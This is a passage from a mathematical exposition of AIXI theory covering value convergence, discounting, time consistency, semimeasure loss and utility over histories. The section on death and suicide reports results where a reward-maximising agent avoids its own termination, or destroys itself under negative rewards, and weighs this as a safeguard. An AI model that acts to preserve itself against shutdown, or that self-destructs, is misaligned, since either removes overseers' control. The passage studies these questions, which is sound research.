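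Linearity also holds partway through a history. If the robot presses "move" and reads A, the weight of the swapped wiring rises to 10/11. Pressing "stay" then has value 0.9 under that wiring and 0 under the normal one, so its value under the mixture is about 0.82.

### Learning the value of one's own policy

A Bayesian agent computes values with ξ, but the world pays according to μ. Leike proves that for the agent's own policy the two values converge. If μ has positive weight in the mixture, then for every policy π, with probability one under μ^π,

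V_ξ^π(hₜ) − V_μ^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

This is on-policy value convergence. Hutter had earlier proved a weaker form, in which the difference vanishes only on average over histories.

The proof uses the fact that the mixture ξ^π is a weighted sum that includes μ^π, so it gives every event at least w_μ times the probability that μ^π gives it. Any event with probability zero under ξ^π therefore has probability zero under μ^π, which means that μ^π is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ^π. The total variation distance D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any future event. By Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, absolute continuity implies that D tends to zero as the history grows, with probability one under μ^π. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, and two such expectations differ by at most D, so the values converge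 too.

For a mixture, the merging follows from how the posterior weight of the true environment μ behaves. When further actions and percepts extend a history h, the weight of μ is multiplied by μ^π(continuation | h) / ξ^π(continuation | h). With probability one under μ^π, the weight converges to a positive limit. Once it has nearly stopped changing, this factor must be close to 1 for almost all continuations, so the two distributions assign nearly the same probabilities to the future. The weight's limit need not be 1, since other environments in the mixture may make the same predictions as μ along this history.

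Merging covers events that no finite amount of data can decide. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of two people who start with different beliefs about a coin's bias and watch the same flips. If they agree on which events have probability zero, they eventually agree on the probability that more than half of the remaining flips will be heads, and even on the probability that the long-run share of heads is exactly ½.

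*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is also close to necessary. For example, the earlier robot has a 70% sensor but considers only 80% and 50%. Its belief assigns positive probability to every finite run of readings, but zero probability to 70% of readings being correct in the long run, which in reality has probability one. If the robot stays in A, its belief settles on the 80% sensor. It then expects an average reward of 0.2 per step but continues to receive 0.3.

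Leike also gives a version with weaker requirements. If the agent's discounting puts nearly all the remaining weight on a bounded number of steps, its predictions need to converge only for the next few percepts. No predictor can merge in the full sense with coins of every possible bias, but Laplace's rule, which estimates each reading's probability from its frequency so far, does so in this weaker sense. It would therefore suit a robot that knows nothing about its sensor's error rate.

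### Actions not taken

The convergence theorem uses the same policy π in the agent's estimate, in the true value and in the process that generates the history. It does not compare π with any other policy. Leike (2016) notes in *Exploration Potential* that the agent's model of the environment need not converge to the truth, and that the agent may never learn the value of the optimal policy.

Suppose that in the true environment, room A gives a reward of 0.5 per step, room B gives 1, and every move succeeds. The robot assigns this environment a weight of 0.4 and assigns 0.6 to an environment with a hole in the doorway, where any move leads to zero reward forever. By linearity, moving to B and staying there has value 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 under the mixture, while staying in A has value 0.5. The Bayes-optimal robot therefore stays. Both environments produce the same percepts for a robot that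 stays, so the weights never change. The robot's estimate of its own value, 0.5, is correct at every step. Its estimate for moving stays at 0.4, although the true value is 1.

The theorem gives some information about the other action if the policy sometimes takes it. When the policy is the same under belief and truth, the distance D after hₜ is the average of the distances after each action, weighted by the actions' probabilities. The distance after an action of probability p is therefore at most D/p if p > 0, but D gives no bound if p = 0.

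For plans that depart from the policy over several steps, this division repeats at each step. Kim and Lee study agents that act at random a fixed fraction of the time. With two available actions and 10% random choices, every action has probability at least 0.05. Their bound on the average error in value after a run of n chosen actions is 2D/0.05ⁿ, which is 16,000 times D for a run of three. The bound guarantees an average error below 0.1 for such a run only if D is below about six millionths.

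## Discounting, horizons and the existence of optimal policies

The optimal value V_ν^∗ is a maximum over infinitely many policies, and such a maximum need not exist. Hutter (2006) uses the following example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, where he remarks that "immortal agents are lazy". An agent has a button that gives a reward only the first time it is pressed, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens at step t. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 10 gives 0.9. If all rewards count equally, it is always better to press one step later. An agent can get arbitrarily close to 1 by waiting long enough, so no policy is optimal. As the wait grows, these policies approach the policy of never pressing, which gets no reward.

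Discounting solves the problem. If a reward at step t has weight 0.9ᵗ, pressing is worth 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5. After step 4, waiting another step loses more to discounting than it gains in reward, so step 4 is best. A fixed lifetime also works. An agent that counts the rewards of its first 10 steps equally and ignores all later ones presses at step 10.

### The existence theorem

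Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy if three conditions hold:

- All rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The sets of actions and percepts are finite.
- The discount weights γₜ are never negative, and their sum is finite.

The button can give infinitely many different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter allow this as long as the history and the action determine the reward. Leike adopts the same theorem but requires a finite set of percepts, which include rewards, so in his setting the button would have to give a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/t and 0 otherwise.

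The proof starts by defining a distance between deterministic policies. Two policies are close if they choose the same actions on every history for many steps. Since there are finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to act during the first m steps. In any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many must therefore agree on step 1. Infinitely many of those also agree on step 2, and so on. These choices together define one policy, and a subsequence of the original sequence agrees with it for more and more steps. Every sequence of policies therefore has a convergent subsequence, which means the space of policies is compact.

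Next, the value has to change continuously with the policy. If two policies agree from step t to step m − 1, only rewards from step m onwards can separate their values. Those rewards have total weight Γₘ, so

|V_ν^π₁(hₜ) − V_ν^π₂(hₜ)| ≤ Γₘ/Γₜ

The right-hand side tends to zero as m grows, because the weights have a finite sum. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the optimal value. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy, and by continuity that policy has the optimal value.

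This gives a policy that is optimal from the first step. Leike's definition also requires the policy to attain the optimal value after every history, including histories the policy never produces. A policy meets this requirement if, at each history, it chooses an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Such a policy loses nothing at the current step, so any shortfall must come from later steps. Repeating this argument up to step m leaves a shortfall of at most Γₘ/Γₜ, which again tends to zero as m grows.

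### What goes wrong without the conditions

Without discounting, value is not a continuous function of the policy in the button example. For the first 999 steps, a policy that presses at step 1,000 acts the same as one that never presses, but their values are 0.999 and 0.

A finite sum of weights is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Lattimore and Hutter's condition is that the expected reward remaining after step t, under whichever policy leaves the most, tends to zero as t grows. This can happen without discounting if the environment's rewards run out. An earlier version of the theorem, in Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), required only that the remaining reward tend to zero for each policy separately. The undiscounted button satisfies this weaker condition, because no reward remains after a press and a policy that never presses receives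 none. Since the button has no optimal policy, it is a counterexample to the 2011 theorem as stated.

Unbounded rewards can cancel the discounting. If pressing the button at time t gives a reward of (1 − 1/t)/0.9ᵗ, its discounted value is 1 − 1/t, and waiting is again always better. With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal action even in a single step. If there is one button for every positive whole number n, and button n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, no button is best. Lattimore and Hutter expect that much of the theory would still hold in this case for policies that come within any chosen ε of the optimum.

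Having a finite set of percepts matters less than having a finite set of actions. The Bellman argument takes a maximum over actions but only a weighted sum over percepts, so it also works with a countably infinite set of percepts. The compactness proof uses a finite set of percepts to keep the number of histories of each length finite.

Continuity is also enough to guarantee that an optimal policy exists when an agent's goal is not a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for any continuous utility function of the whole history.

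### Effective horizons

The remaining weight Γₜ also determines how far ahead an agent needs to plan. Leike defines the effective horizon Hₜ(ε) as the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε, so the next k steps contain at least a fraction 1 − ε of the remaining weight. The last two columns of the table use ε = 0.1, with a lifetime of m = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and β = 2.

| Discounting | Weight γₜ | Remaining weight Γₜ | Effective horizon Hₜ(ε), before rounding up | At step 100 | At step 900 |
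|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1/m up to step m, then 0 | (m − t + 1)/m | (m − t + 1)(1 − ε) | 811 | 91 |
| Geometric | γᵗ | γᵗ/(1 − γ) | ln ε / ln γ | 22 | 22 |
| Power | t^(−β) | about t^(1−β)/(β − 1) | about (ε^(1/(1−β)) − 1)t | about 900 | about 8,100 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | about 2e^(−√t) | about 2√t · ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)² | about 51 | about 143 |

The factor 2 in the last horizon is missing from Leike's table, but it follows from his formula for Γₜ.

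Under geometric discounting the horizon never changes. One can justify geometric discounting by supposing that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and cares about nothing afterwards. But Hutter points out that for every fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but far too few for chess. Under power discounting the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing because no one has to choose a time scale in advance, and he suggests that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. Whether the horizon grows also affects exploration and regret.

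The truncation lemma bounds the error from ignoring the distant future. Let V_ν^{π,m} be the value of π when only the rewards before step m count, still divided by Γₜ. Then

|V_ν^{π,m}(hₜ) − V_ν^π(hₜ)| ≤ Γₘ/Γₜ

because the missing rewards are at most 1 each and have total weight Γₘ. With m = t + Hₜ(ε), the error is at most ε. An agent that follows the best plan for those steps therefore loses at most ε compared with an optimal policy. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 it has to plan 22 steps ahead, which for the robot's two actions and two readings still means about 18 trillion continuations.

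A policy that is ε-optimal at the start may not stay ε-optimal. With weights 0.9ᵗ, the total weight is 9, so the best policy for the button has a normalised value of 0.492/9, or about 0.055, and never pressing is within 0.06 of the optimum at step 1. At step 4 the remaining weight is smaller, so pressing at once has a normalised value of 0.075, and never pressing is no longer within 0.06 of the optimum. A policy that is exactly optimal at the start avoids this problem because it takes optimal actions after every history it can reach.

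Allowing a small ε also makes optimal behaviour easier to compute. If two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but computing ever better estimates may never establish the tie. Leike and Hutter show that no program can approximate AIXI's choices so that its answers eventually settle on the right ones, but that a program can do this for an ε-optimal version of AIXI.

### Time consistency

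So far the weight of a reward has depended only on when it arrives, apart from the common factor 1/Γₜ. Lattimore and Hutter also let it depend on when the agent is planning. They write dₜᵏ for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal under every step's weights.

An agent that always gives weight 1 to the current step and the next one, and weight 0 to everything later, is not time-consistent. At step 1 it plans to press the button at step 2. At step 2, pressing gives a reward of 1/2 and waiting until step 3 to press gives 2/3, so it waits, and the same thing happens at every later step. It waits forever and receives no reward, although each plan was optimal under its weights at the time. A growing horizon does not solve the problem in general. Hutter warns that an agent that plans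 up to step k² when it is at step k can also perform very badly.

The short window is only part of the explanation. An agent that looks two steps ahead but also weights rewards by 0.9ᵗ presses at step 4, because pressing then is worth 0.75 and pressing one step later is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Lattimore and Hutter characterise all time-consistent weights. Weights are time-consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

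dₜᵏ = αₖ · dₜ¹ for all t ≥ k

One direction is easy, since multiplying all weights by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. For the other, suppose the weights at step k are not a multiple of those at step 1. Then there are two later steps, t₁ and t₂, whose relative weight has changed. Offer the agent a choice between a reward x at t₁ and a reward y at t₂, with x/y strictly between the old and the new value of the ratio of the weight at t₂ to the weight at t₁. The agent prefers one reward at step 1 and the other at step k. (If one of the weights has become zero, a similar choice works.)

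The usual theory satisfies this condition. At step k it gives the reward at step t the weight γₜ/Γₖ, which is Γ₁/Γₖ times its weight at step 1. Any choice of γₜ with a finite sum, including power discounting, is therefore time-consistent.

The condition is much more restrictive if weights may depend only on the delay t − k. A reward one step away must then have the same weight at step 2 as at step 1, and so on for every delay. Together with the condition above, this forces each weight to be a constant multiple of the previous one, so geometric discounting is the only time-consistent choice of this kind. The economist Robert Strotz had shown this for continuous time in 1955.

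Hyperbolic discounting, with weights 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), depends only on the delay and is not geometric. Economists use it to explain why many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. With κ = 1 and time in weeks, $50 in three weeks is worth 12.5, less than $20 now. Three years earlier, the $50 was worth about 0.31 and the $20 about 0.13, so the preference was reversed. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulates geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting for an agent that knows the simple MDP it acts in, and reproduces several of the theoretical results.

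Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured with the agent's weights at step 1, by the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next. Suppose an agent uses the weights 0.9ᵗ but looks only 50 steps ahead. Each new step adds one more small weight, and the bound is about 0.05, compared with a total weight of 9. With equal weights and a two-step window, the weights change by 1 at each step, and the bound is too large to be useful. Many chess programs search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in such games because few of them reward delay as the button does.

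An agent that knows its discount weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. It then looks for a policy from which no single self gains by deviating, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists under their conditions. There may be several. For the two-step agent, one presses at every even step and earns 1/2, and another presses at every odd step from the third onwards and earns 2/3. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* takes the same approach to agents whose discount factor changes over time.

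### Average and discounted value

Another way to avoid choosing a discount is to maximise the long-run average reward. Hutter compares the average (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m, as m grows, with the discounted value from step k onwards, as k grows. For every sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, if both converge and the discount weights never increase, the two limits are equal. Earlier comparisons mostly assumed an ergodic MDP, in which the agent can always get back to every state, but Hutter notes that the real world is not ergodic, since losing an arm is irreversible.

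The average reward can converge even when the discounted value does not. If rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the average tends to ½, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between about 0.53 and 0.47. If the runs grow longer (one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on), the average still tends to ½, but the geometrically discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), whose horizon grows in proportion to k, the discounted value also tends to ½.

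If the runs double in length each time, the average keeps moving between about ⅓ and ⅔. Yet with weights 1/(k ln² k), whose horizon grows faster than k, the discounted value converges to ½. Hutter proves the general rule using the ratio Γₖ/γₖ, which is closely related to the effective horizon. If this ratio grows at least in proportion to k, convergence of the average implies convergence of the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to k, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average. Power discounting satisfies both conditions, so either limit exists exactly when the other does.

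The theorem compares two limits for one sequence of rewards, and policies can still rank differently under the two criteria. Suppose pressing the button at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t at every step from then on. With weights 0.9ᵗ, pressing at step 4 is still best, and both the average and the later discounted value are then 0.75. But pressing later always gives a higher average, so again no policy maximises the average.

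### Where policy independence enters

Compactness is a property of the set of policies, and Γₘ depends only on the weights, so neither involves the environment. Effective horizons and the truncation lemma for a single policy therefore hold even if the environment depends on the policy. Hutter's comparison also holds in that case, because it applies to any sequence of rewards.

The existence proof also assumes that two policies that agree until step m − 1 receive the same rewards until then, which follows from policy independence. Suppose instead that a vendor reads the agent's program in advance and works out the step t at which the agent would first press the button. At step 1 the vendor gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/t, or nothing if the agent would never press, and no other rewards follow. Pressing later always raises the expected reward, but never pressing gives none, so there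 is no optimal policy. This holds even though rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and percepts. Discounting, for example with weight 0.9ᵏ at step k, doesn't help because the only reward comes at step 1.

Even without full policy independence, a best deterministic policy exists at the start if changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on early percepts. For example, if the vendor reads only the program's plan for the first 100 steps, and pays nothing when that plan contains no press, then planning to press at step 100 is optimal.

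A random policy can do better than the best deterministic one when the environment depends on the policy. The Bellman equation rules this out in a fixed environment. Suppose a mechanic reads the program and disconnects the original button at the step where the program is most likely to press it first. Every deterministic policy then earns nothing, while a policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button at step 3 or step 4 has a discounted value of at least 0.243.

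Time-consistent weights no longer guarantee consistent plans either. If the agent lost some reward by pressing the vendor's button, it would want to be a program that presses, but after receiving the payment it would do better not to press, whatever its discounting. Learning can also fail. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that agents which learn the values of actions cannot converge to a policy unless it is ratifiable, meaning that it is a best response to the environment it brings about. Such agents may therefore fail to find an optimal policy even when one exists.

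## When no further percept arrives

So far we have assumed that a percept follows every action, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to 1. Under AIXI's mixture ξ they can sum to less than 1, because its environments are programs, and a program may return a few percepts and then compute forever without returning another. The value function must therefore assign a number to the case where no percept comes, and that number can change what the agent does.

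### Why the mixture loses probability

The programs that stop can't simply be left out, because no program can list exactly the environments that never stop. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose such a list could be computed. Then the mixture of the environments on it would be computable too, and a second program could compute and return, at every step, a reading to which the mixture gives probability at most ½. This second program never stops either, so it is on the list with some weight w, and the mixture gives its first n readings a probability of at least w. But by construction that probability is at most 2^(−n), which eventually falls below w, a contradiction.

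A list of all programs, including those that stop, is easy to make, and this is why Hutter's class consists of semimeasures. The semimeasure loss is the probability that is missing after a history h and an action a:

L_ν(ha) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | ha)

For example, suppose a mixture contains two programs, each with weight ½. One returns the reading A forever, and the other returns A three times and then nothing more. The mixture predicts the first three readings with certainty. At the fourth step it gives A probability ½ and every other reading probability 0, so the loss is ½. If a fourth reading arrives, the second program's weight becomes 0, and the loss is 0 from then on.

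Wyeth and Hutter prove in *Value Under Ignorance* that a semimeasure which gives the empty history probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure on the set of finite and infinite histories. In that measure, the probability missing at a given point is the probability that the history ends there. In the example, the history is "A, A, A" with probability ½ and an endless run of A with probability ½. The missing probability is therefore mathematically well defined, but the theorem does not specify what an ending represents.

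### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat the end of the percept sequence as the agent's death. A policy chooses an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so if no further percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" compares death as a semimeasure's missing probability with a more familiar model, a state that the agent cannot leave. To construct this state, the missing probability is assigned to a new percept that has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it has occurred. The new environment is a proper probability measure, and every policy has the same value in it as in the old one, because the added terms all contain a reward of 0. An agent that maximises value with a semimeasure therefore behaves as if death gave a reward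 of 0 at every step, although nobody specified that reward.

This makes the agent's choice depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose an agent can go on forever at a reward of −0.5 per step, or take an action after which no percept arrives. Going on has value −0.5 and ending has value 0, so the agent prefers to end. Adding 1 to every reward raises the value of going on to 0.5 but leaves the value of ending at 0, so the agent then prefers to go on.

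Adding a constant c to all rewards changes a policy's value by c · S, where S is the share of the remaining discount weight that falls on steps whose percept arrives, averaged over histories. In a proper probability measure, S is 1 for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With semimeasure loss, S can differ between policies, so the ranking can change. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number still preserves the ranking.

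The ranking can change even when no reward is negative. In an example of Wyeth and Hutter's, a safe action gives reward 1, and a risky action gives reward 2 but ends the history with probability ½ before the reward arrives. The weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always acting safely gives S = 1 and value 1, while always taking the risk gives S = ⅓ and value ⅔. Subtracting 1 from both rewards changes these values to 0 and ⅓, so the risky policy becomes the better one.

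Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows the true environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

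### What the agent comes to believe about its death

AIXI does not know the true risk, so it estimates it with ξ. Suppose that at every step there is a 0.1 probability that no percept arrives, and that the agent gives equal prior weight to this environment, μ, and its normalised version, μ_norm, which scales the percept probabilities up so that they sum to 1. Each percept that arrives is evidence for μ_norm, because μ gave it only 0.9 times the probability that μ_norm did. After 20 percepts, the weight of μ has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.11, and the agent estimates the risk at the next step at about 1.1%, while the true risk is 10%.

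Martin and colleagues prove that the weight of μ relative to μ_norm never rises, because only the agent's death would be evidence for μ over μ_norm, and the agent can't update after it dies. They also prove that if μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along its own history, whatever the true risk. They state this result with μ-probability one, which means little in the example, since an agent that faces a 10% risk of death at every step will almost surely die. But their proof also bounds the prediction errors under μ_norm, so the result applies to an agent that survives.

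The estimate need not fall for actions that the agent avoids. If one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps. Like the robot that never tries the doorway, it gets no evidence about the action it avoids. It may go on believing that the jump would kill it, and in this case that belief protects it.

### Recursive and iterative value

The derivation of the Bellman equation from the total reward used the fact that the probabilities of all continuations sum to 1. With a semimeasure this step fails, and two definitions of value that used to agree come apart. The recursive value satisfies the Bellman equation and multiplies each reward by the probability that its own percept arrives:

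V_ν^π(hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) Σₖ Σ ν^π(aₜeₜ … aₖeₖ | hₜ) · γₖrₖ

where k runs from t upwards and the inner sum runs over all continuations up to step k. The iterative value, which Hutter originally used for AIXI, collects all rewards up to a last step m and multiplies their total by the probability of the whole continuation:

W_ν^π(hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) lim Σ ν^π(aₜeₜ … aₘeₘ | hₜ) · (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ)

where the limit is for m → ∞. A history that ends before step m contributes nothing to this sum, so its early rewards are lost too. The recursive value counts every reward received, while the iterative value counts only those in histories that go on forever.

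Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an agent that makes one choice. Action α gives a reward of 1 and ends the history. Action β gives a small reward ε, followed by 0 forever. Before division by Γ₁, the recursive values are γ₁ for α and εγ₁ for β, while the iterative values are 0 and εγ₁. An agent that maximises iterative value therefore chooses β, however small ε is, and fails to maximise expected reward. They explain that the iterative definition was adapted from the search methods of game-playing programs for use in random environments, and that it causes problems only when histories can end. Under a proper probability measure, V and W are equal.

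Leike leaves open whether an environment should be able to end, and prefers the recursive value because it is easier to compute. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces estimates that converge to it, even though one may never know how close they are. Since rewards are not negative, the recursive total can only rise as the program includes more future steps. The estimates of each probability also rise, so the program can look further ahead and refine the probabilities at the same time. The iterative total also rises with more computing time, but it can fall as m grows and histories end. When an estimate is low, nobody can tell whether the program needs more time or the history has ended.

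The proof that this matters uses an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of ½ at every step. The other starts a test. At step t of the test, the environment runs a fixed program on input t and returns a reward of 1 if and when the program halts. If the program fails to halt on some input, no further percept arrives. The iterative value of the test is 1 if the program halts on every input and 0 otherwise, so even an approximately optimal agent has to know which of these is the case. No limit-computable procedure can determine this for all programs. The recursive value of the test is the share of the total discount that falls on the steps before the first failure, which a computer can approximate from below by running the program on more and more inputs.

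A program can therefore approximate an ε-optimal version of recursive AIXI. For iterative AIXI, Leike and Hutter construct universal mixtures for which no such approximation exists. This difference disappears when the lifetime is fixed.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose another reading, in which a program that stops producing output has failed to predict the next percept. This need not mean that the world or the agent has ended. The missing probability then belongs to the possible continuations, but the agent does not know how to divide it among them.

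A semimeasure ν read this way stands for a whole set of probability measures, called a credal set. It contains every measure p that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. To value a policy with such a set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db

where b runs from 0 to infinity and ν(u ≥ b) is what ν assigns to the event that the utility is at least b. For a proper probability measure this is the ordinary expectation. For the semimeasures considered here and a bounded u, it is the lowest expectation that any measure in the credal set gives.

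Suppose the robot will get one more reading, which gives a reward of 1 if it is B and 0.4 if it is A. The mixture gives B probability 0.5 and A probability 0.3, so 0.2 is missing. The utility is certain to be at least 0.4, and ν puts a lower bound of 0.5 on the probability that it exceeds 0.4. The integral is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Giving the missing 0.2 to A, the worse reading, yields the same result, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Giving it to B instead yields 0.82, the highest expectation in the set. The recursive value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62, which is below this range because it assigns the missing 0.2 a reward of 0, and neither reading gives that reward.

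If A gave a reward of 0, the recursive value and the Choquet integral would both be 0.5. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value (without the division by Γₜ) when there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and 0 is among them. Under these conditions, the worst continuation of a history has rewards of 0 forever, which adds nothing to the total, just as death adds nothing.

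The example with the safe and the risky action does not meet this condition, since its rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation after a missing percept pays 1 per step, so the risky policy receives 2 while percepts arrive and at least 1 afterwards:

| Value | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | 2/3 |
| Iterative | 1 | 0 |
| Choquet integral | 1 | 4/3 |

The Choquet integral reverses the choice. It also removes the problem with the zero point, because adding a constant to every possible reward changes every policy's value by the same amount. Subtracting 1 from both rewards gives values of 0 and ⅓, so the risky policy still has the higher value.

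The integral also applies to utilities that are not sums of rewards, as long as they are continuous, meaning that histories which agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Wyeth and Hutter show that the integral equals an ordinary expectation over finite and infinite histories if each finite history has the utility of its worst continuation. Under the death reading, a finite history can instead have any utility. With negative rewards, for instance, the sum received before death is higher than the sum in the worst continuation, and no Choquet integral reproduces the resulting values.

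This freedom can make the value harder to compute. The probability that a history ends exactly at h is ν(h) minus the probabilities of all its extensions by one step. Estimates of both terms rise as computation continues, so the estimate of their difference can rise or fall. The Choquet integral avoids such differences. For a computable utility, one can approximate the integral by starting with the lowest utility possible at the outset and adding, for each history, its probability times the amount by which its last step raises the lowest utility still possible. These amounts are never negative, so the estimates only rise. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility is continuous and both it and the environment are lower semicomputable, then the optimal value is also lower semicomputable. Under the death reading with negative rewards, the value generally is not.

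The practical gain is modest, because Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal agent needs only a limit-computable value, and dividing by the probability of the past often destroys lower semicomputability anyway. Wyeth and Hutter point out, however, that the agent can avoid this division, because a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later, except after histories of probability zero. Lower semicomputability can also help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, converges to AIXI.

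### Choosing a reading

The death reading has the advantage of using ordinary probabilities and expected utility, with no need for a rule for handling ignorance. It is plausible if one believes that the world is one of the programs in the mixture. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a risk of death, and in a note on the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls the death reading insufficiently justified. A robot's destruction could just as well appear in its model as an endless run of blank readings, with no semimeasure loss. A program may also stop producing output when nothing threatens the robot.

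The theorem about vanishing loss also has different implications under the two readings. If loss means death, a surviving AIXI becomes badly overconfident about its safety, but if loss means a failure to predict, AIXI is only shifting weight towards programs that do predict, as it should.

The weak point of the ignorance reading is that it assumes the worst case, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that not knowing how to divide the missing probability is no reason to expect the worst. The worst case also depends on which rewards the interface allows. If the lowest allowed reward is −100, every missing percept counts as −100 per step, even if no program in the mixture ever predicts that reward.

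A third option is to normalise. In the one-reading example, this means dividing 0.62 by 0.8, which gives 0.775, a value between the worst and best cases. Adding a constant to all rewards then does no harm. Wyeth and Hutter consider normalisation promising but find no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. The usual method, which Solomonoff introduced, also has a computability drawback. Leike and Hutter report that his normalised prior for sequences is limit computable but not lower semicomputable, so it cannot be approximated from below.

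## Reward as a percept or utility over histories

All the value functions so far express the agent's goal as a numerical reward inside each percept, so the agent gets no reward when a percept is missing. A designer can instead define utility over whole histories or over the hidden states in the agent's model of its environment. The choice matters most when an agent can interfere with its own percepts.

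### Three places for the goal

In Hutter's formulation the agent maximises the expected value of

γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

where rₖ is part of the percept eₖ. The agent does not know in advance what earns reward, and learns it along with everything else about ν. Rewards are therefore also evidence. If a supervisor who can see the robot paid 1 whenever it was really in room B, the robot could infer its room from the reward, however bad its sensor. As *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) explains, data can separate two models that predict the same observations but different rewards, provided that the policy takes the actions where they differ.

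A utility function over histories gives a number to every infinite history, and the agent maximises

V_{ν,u}^π = E[u(a₁e₁a₂e₂ …)]

under the history distribution ν^π. The discounted sum of rewards is one choice of u, but u can also favour histories in which the robot sees both rooms, and the percepts then need no reward. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, lets the agent weigh several candidate utility functions in the light of its history. The weighted average is again a function of the history.

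Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, bases utility on a learned model. The agent first picks the program that best explains its history h,

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · ρ(q)

where P(h | q) is the probability that program q returns the percepts in h, and ρ(q) is the prior weight of q, which halves with every extra bit of length. With q = λ(h), the utility is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

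where z runs over the possible sequences of internal states of q. The agent adds up these utilities over time with discount weights. For the robot with the faulty sensor, z is a sequence of rooms, and u_q could be 1 if the last room is B and 0 otherwise. After "move, A", the utility is then 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, while the reward is 0.

### What carries over

The chronological condition, the posterior weights and the merging theorem never mention rewards, so they hold for all three kinds of goal. A policy's value is still linear in the environment, and optimal value is still convex, because the proofs only need the expectation of a fixed bounded function. The Bellman equation loses its reward term:

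V_{ν,u}^∗(h) = max_a Σ_e ν(e | ha) · V_{ν,u}^∗(hae)

Wyeth and Hutter's existence theorem for continuous utilities also applies to Hibbard's goal, because his utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step and the discount weights have a finite sum.

On-policy value convergence needs a new divisor. If u is continuous, the spread between the highest and lowest utility still possible after h shrinks to zero as h grows, so the expected utilities under ξ and μ converge trivially. Dividing by this spread makes the theorem nontrivial. The rescaled utility lies between 0 and 1, so the earlier proof applies to it. For discounted rewards that can take any value from 0 to 1, the spread is Γₜ, the usual divisor.

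An agent that keeps the same u for its whole life is time-consistent. But assuming that an agent maximises some utility over histories does not restrict its behaviour. For any deterministic policy, if u adds 2^(−k) for every step k at which the action is the one the policy would choose, then that policy is optimal in every environment. Dewey noted that any agent can be described as a utility maximiser in this way, so the description does not help predict what an agent will do unless something is known about u.

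### The delusion box

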